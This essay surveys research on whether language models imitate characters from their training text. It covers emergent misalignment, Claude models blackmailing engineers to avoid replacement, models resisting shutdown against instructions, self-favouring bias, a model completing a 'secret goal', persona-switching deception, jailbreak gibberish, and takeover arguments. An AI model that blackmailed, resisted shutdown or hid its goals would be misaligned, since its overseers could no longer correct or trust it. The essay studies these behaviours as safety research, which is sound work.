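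Ramonsky warned in 2002 that slaves have a history of revolting, but gave no reason why a machine would resemble a slave. Marks and colleagues do give a reason, which is that a model trained on human writing may imitate the resentful servants in fiction. But fiction also contains many contented servants, and the argument doesn't establish which kind a model will imitate. The researchers report that, in their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 has not expressed resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort about being a commercial product.

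### Villains in the training data

Engineers can also bring out a bad character by accident. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. The fine-tuning strengthened patterns of activity linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When the researchers artificially strengthened individual patterns in well-behaved models, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Weakening the patterns in misbehaving models made their behaviour almost normal again. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that matched these patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

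*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) reports a "toxic persona" pattern that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* describes similar patterns that control a model's character traits.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model began producing claims that AI should enslave humans, and its rate of misaligned answers on unrelated topics rose from 0% to about 20%, according to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026).

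Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write such code. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is an honest programmer and 2% that it is a malicious one. An honest programmer leaves a serious flaw in 1% of programs and a malicious one in 60%. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is

(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 55%,

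and after two it is about 99%. But if the user has asked for a flawed program, perhaps for a class on security, both kinds of programmer will write one, and the probability stays at about 2%. Experiments bear this out. When researchers trained on the same code but changed the prompts to request the flaws, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

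This is strong evidence that the models imitate a kind of person, and human comparisons are useful for predicting that imitation. It is weak evidence of a plan to enslave anyone, because a machine with that goal would do better to keep quiet about it. The search through web documents shows which texts the patterns respond to, but only an experiment that changes the texts can show whether those texts caused the behaviour.

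### Blackmail and stories about AI

The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on a test in which earlier models often blackmailed people. In one version of the test, which is set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 often used blackmail to stop engineers from replacing it with a different model. Models from other companies did similar things, and some earlier Claude models used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

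The improvement may be smaller than it looks. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of two of the published scenarios, on blackmail and corporate espionage, in which newer models from several companies refused or hedged. But the scenarios are public, so developers may have trained their models to handle them. A proper test would need harder, less well-known ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's models had done it. They concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tasks in which the model acts on its own. When given such a task, the model treated it as the start of a dramatic story and continued it along the lines of the science fiction it had learned from. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario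 had a name other than Claude.

The name test shows that the Claude character restrains something in the model. This could be a tendency to imitate fictional AIs, a fear of death copied from humans, or reasoning about how to reach a goal, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

Other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support the explanation from stories. They took a model that had not been post-trained, trained it on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it ordinary chat training. None of the stories were about blackmail specifically. The model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

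Copying a plot can't explain everything, however. Training on about 10,000 examples of the AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked as well as a set 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. Values that the model learned to explain to others carried over to its own actions, as people hope will happen with children. But all of these figures come from a company testing its own product, and the company has an interest in blaming the internet for that product's behaviour.

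Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more controlled test of whether texts about hostile AI make models behave worse. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Then they asked the models thousands of questions in which an AI chooses between a good action and a bad one that would help it gain power, survive or reach another goal. They had written extra training documents about the situations in some of the questions, but not the others.

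| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, situations with extra documents | Bad choices, held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so the figures of 45% and 51% show no strong tendency either way. The extra bad examples also had no effect on the held-back situations. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary model, perhaps because it had learned to recognize bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier to discourage. The benefit of good examples is much clearer and lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the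 time, against 34% for the ordinary model.

The questions test what a model predicts an AI assistant will do, so they measure imitation by design. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones and only had to pick an answer. Still, the experiment undermines the simple claim that training a model on frightening stories about AI makes it behave badly. It suggests that a model's behavior depends more on whether its training text also describes AIs that behave well.

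### Three reasons to resist a shutdown

In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models worked through questions and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more questions. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that resistance reached 97% even when the instructions explicitly forbade interference. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Some models therefore do resist shutdown, but the behaviour is far from universal.

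*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that choosing to keep running doesn't show that a model has a motive to survive. A model might have copied the human fear of death. It might be acting out a story about a rebellious computer. Or it might want to finish its task, like the malaria program. Changing the scenario would help to tell these apart:

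| Change to the scenario | Copied fear of ending | Acting out a story | Pursuing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has finished the task | Resists | Resists if the plot suggests it | Accepts |
| A replacement will do the task better | Resists | Resists if the plot suggests it | Accepts |
| A dull memo gives the same facts | Resists | Mostly accepts | Resists |

In Schlatter's experiment the task was always unfinished, so the behaviour fits goal-directed reasoning, but this doesn't rule out the other explanations. Some evidence also supports copying. Cocola and colleagues recount that in 2023 Grosse and colleagues looked for the training documents that most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of them was about a human struggling to survive in a desert. This suggests that the assistant copied a human motive rather than the plot of a robot story,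 but the evidence covers only one statement and no actions.

*Existential Indifference* describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues that comes closer to the second row of the table. A model has to decide whether a company should upgrade its software. In one version the model is the software already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. A model is biased towards itself if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that an AI would be as likely to favour a random tadpole as itself. The test can detect a bias towards itself, but a model might show that bias because it is copying people who defend their jobs. Researchers could check by asking the model to judge between two human employees and seeing whether it invents similar excuses for the one who already has the post.

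In the clearest case of a model acting out a story, Marks and colleagues supplied the beginning of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, up to a remark about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded such a goal. Many list members would recognize the example, because Yudkowsky described a paperclip-making machine to the Extropians list in 2003. That machine has since become a stock character, and a model asked to supply a secret goal for an AI uses the character's goal.

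### Behaviour unlike any human's

Language models also do things that no human character would do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out internally that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was true. Some models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. A model asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times may eventually produce text that looks like its training data.

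Marks and colleagues discuss all of these examples and attribute most of them to flaws in the performance. A novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a competent chemist, and getting the novelist drunk could change how a character behaves. This explanation is plausible for the arithmetic, but it makes the persona account hard to refute if humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for it and inhuman behaviour counts as a mistake. They do say, however, that output serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a hidden message, would count against the account.

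One of their own experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a *user* says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, one that the model likes and one that would help poison a city's water supply. The passage stops just before the result. In one version, where heads meant the harmless task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model had put both outcomes at around 50% in most versions. The Assistant wasn't speaking, so its preferences had affected the model's account of the world outside the character. The preference here was good, but a bad one could affect the model's account in the same way.

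A system could also deceive people even if none of the characters it plays is dishonest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth and Alice would never be asked, so checking each character's honesty would not reveal the deception.

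### The actress and the drunks

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. An article in the book's online supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, explains why they think learning from human text won't prevent this.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar as an individual. She doesn't get drunk in the process. If she did, she might confuse one drunk with another, so training her to predict better would tend to keep her sober. People often predict anger by letting themselves feel a little of it, but this works because human brains are alike. A language model starts out unlike any human, so it can't use this shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that its kind or angry words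 are a mask over something that "isn't very human-like at all".

The argument shows that angry words do not imply angry feelings. It is less convincing about other traits, because a dislike of spreadsheets, unlike drunkenness, would not spoil the actress's work. She also has motives from her life outside the theatre. The standard Yudkowsky applied to everyone else on the lists requires him to explain how a language model would get motives that differ from those of its characters.

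He and Soares do have an answer, which Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour.
2. What an AI with such drives would want most is a world that humans would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world and get what it wanted.
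4. It would therefore do so.

The cause in the first step is real. Training can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without human examples to copy, as it does in programs that learn chess only from wins and losses. Marks and colleagues accept this and think the persona account may become less reliable as developers do more post-training. They had not noticed such a decline during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

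Carlsmith doubts that the drives will be as strange as the book expects. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, so later training can more easily turn those concepts into motives. Carlsmith observes that models have mostly misbehaved for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task or playing a villain. He complains that pessimists count bad behaviour as evidence but ignore good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

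His point about concepts makes humanlike motives more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since a model can understand honesty without valuing it. The record of recognizable misbehaviour is weaker evidence, because people most easily notice what they already have words for. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a reply by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The charge of unfalsifiability partly applies to the image of the mask. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even an AI trained only on humanity's kindest words would be giving a performance, so kind behaviour could never count against their view. Evidence from inside the network could count against it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers activated the patterns that represent sycophancy or secrecy in human characters and the Assistant itself became sycophantic or secretive,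 so the mask and whatever wears it share at least some machinery.

Carlsmith's other reply is that a safe AI may not need humanlike motives. The second and third steps assume a machine that cares about the long-term future and pursues its aims as hard as it can. Developers could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, whatever its reasons, much as an image classifier can identify cats reliably without seeing them as we do. This approach avoids the dispute over human nature, but Carlsmith acknowledges that a machine with even a few long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its refusals didn't cover. A review in Lawfare likewise judged the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment will be or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over.

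Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, still thinks the motives of current systems may turn out to be quite alien, and that this would make their behaviour in new situations harder to predict. Relying on machines with strange drives and greater intelligence than people to turn down power seems to him "extremely dangerous", and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might have to try it.
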